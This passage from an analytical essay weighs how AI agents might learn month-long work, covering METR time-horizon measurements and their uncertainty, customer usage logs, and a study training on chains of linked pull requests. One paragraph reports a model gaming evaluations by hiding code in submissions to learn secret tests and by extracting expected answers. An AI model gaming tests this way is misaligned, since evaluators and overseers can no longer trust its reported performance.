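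Speed also helps, since METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 167-hour project in 33 hours and could attempt more than 250 in a row in a year. But if success depends on whether customers come back after three months, the developer gets at most four rounds of feedback a year, however fast the agent works. Douglas accepts a similar limit in biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

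Long projects are also much harder to simulate than traffic. GIGAFLOW needed only roads, vehicles and a reward that a computer could calculate, but a realistic office simulation would need colleagues who misunderstand requests and clients who change their minds. METR notes that most months-long tasks require collaboration, although its own tasks are all self-contained. Language models could play the colleagues, but in October 2025 Karpathy had not seen anyone use self-play convincingly with language models.

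Agents can also exploit mistakes in the environment. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The simulated cars in Tartu similarly avoided a penalty by driving around the stop line. Mechanize's approach therefore seems more promising for tasks of a few hours, where an engineer can check the results, than for month-long projects.

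### A working week without project records

Agents have improved quickly without any publicly known large collection of project records. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured 50% time horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and by November the horizon had reached about 40 hours.

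These figures are imprecise because METR had few long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

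Outside analysts have more confidence in the trend than in the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in those time estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the latest measurements, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

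Using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, Fithian (2026) showed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily after that. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Going from a week to a month could likewise be harder than the trend implies. On trend, that step would take about seven months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 14 at the seven-month doubling time that METR originally found.

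Even with these uncertainties, agents can complete many tasks that take people a day or more. Developers keep much of their training data secret, so some may have bought project records privately. But buying 10,000 usable records would involve thousands of workers, which would be hard to keep secret. Developers more likely built these agents mainly with other data and with reinforcement learning, which works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

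This is the strongest evidence that agents may not need many project records, but it applies best to the kind of work METR measures. METR describes its standard tasks as well specified, checkable by computer, and suitable for a newcomer who knows nothing about the organisation. Most jobs require more background knowledge and more contact with other people. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

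METR's newer tests of judgement support the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a separate test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee.

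Project records might help with this kind of work because they show what experienced people do when no automatic test exists. But scoring an argument doesn't take a month, so the length of the task can't be the only difficulty. Developers could start with recordings of experts making and explaining judgements in sessions of an hour or two, which cost far less than records of complete projects.

### Logs from agents in use

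Companies that sell agents can also learn from their customers, as Tesla does. An agent's log contains exactly what the agent received and did, along with the user's replies, and recording it requires no camera. Customers already have a reason to use the agent, so the log is by-product data. Douglas thought widespread use could bring large gains even if models learned from experience a thousand times less efficiently than people.

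Customer use could soon produce more usable logs than a developer could reasonably commission. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 customers each give an agent one week-long task a month. If only 1% of the logs are complete, come with the customer's permission and show clearly whether the work succeeded, the developer gets 12,000 usable logs a year. If half of all commissioned recordings were usable, getting 12,000 usable week-long recordings from people paid $100 an hour would cost about $96 million.

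However, these logs mostly show the agent's work rather than a skilled person's, so a model that copied all of them would also learn the agent's mistakes. Physical Intelligence dealt with a similar problem by labelling the quality of its robots' attempts, and an agent developer could do the same. The corrections would probably be the most valuable parts of the logs. When an accountant rejects an agent's plan and explains why, the developer gets an expert's judgement about a situation the agent reached. This resembles the DAgger method, except that the customer pays for the expert's time.

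Developers could also copy Tesla's triggers by saving only the parts of logs where a user undoes a change, rewrites a draft or takes over the work. But business customers may be much less willing to share confidential projects than Tesla owners are to share a few seconds of road footage.

Logs of month-long projects will also be scarce at first, because customers won't trust an agent with a month-long project if it usually fails after a week. As agents improve, customers can give them longer tasks, and the logs from those tasks can help train the next model. Developers must first get agents to handle each new task length without logs of that length, but the growth in the time horizons METR measures suggests that they can, at least in software.

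### A test with 239 long examples

*daVinci-Agency* gives some idea of what long examples add by comparing chains of pull requests that referred to one another with two simpler kinds of example. GLM-4.6 learned from its own attempts, so its improvement did not come from copying a stronger model.

| Training examples | Number | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.441 |
| Single pull requests | 2,786 | 0.315 |
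| Pull requests from around the same time | 600 | 0.425 |
| Chains of linked pull requests | 239 | 0.475 |

Only the linked chains raised the average. This supports the idea that models learn something from connected work that they don't learn from separate pieces, even when there are many more of the pieces. But the model trained on single pull requests fell from 0.608 to 0.166 on a standard test of fixing software problems. A drop that large suggests that those examples had some other fault, which would exaggerate the benefit of linking.

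The percentages also make the gain on Toolathlon look larger than it is. The test has 108 tasks, and the 47% improvement means the model completed 25 instead of 17. The 148% difference between it and the model trained on 66,000 other examples is partly because that model scored lower after its training than before. On one customer-service test, training on the linked chains slightly lowered the score. Three smaller models from another family improved by only 0.004 to 0.012 on average.

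Longer chains seemed to help. When the researchers had the model complete more of each chain, the average example grew from 59,000 tokens to 85,000, and scores on two of the tests rose by up to 8% in relative terms. They stopped at five pull requests because the model did not succeed often enough on longer chains. A better agent could complete longer chains, which would let developers generate longer examples without recording anyone's screen. This will be easiest in software, where programmers already leave a public history of their work and a computer can test much of the result.
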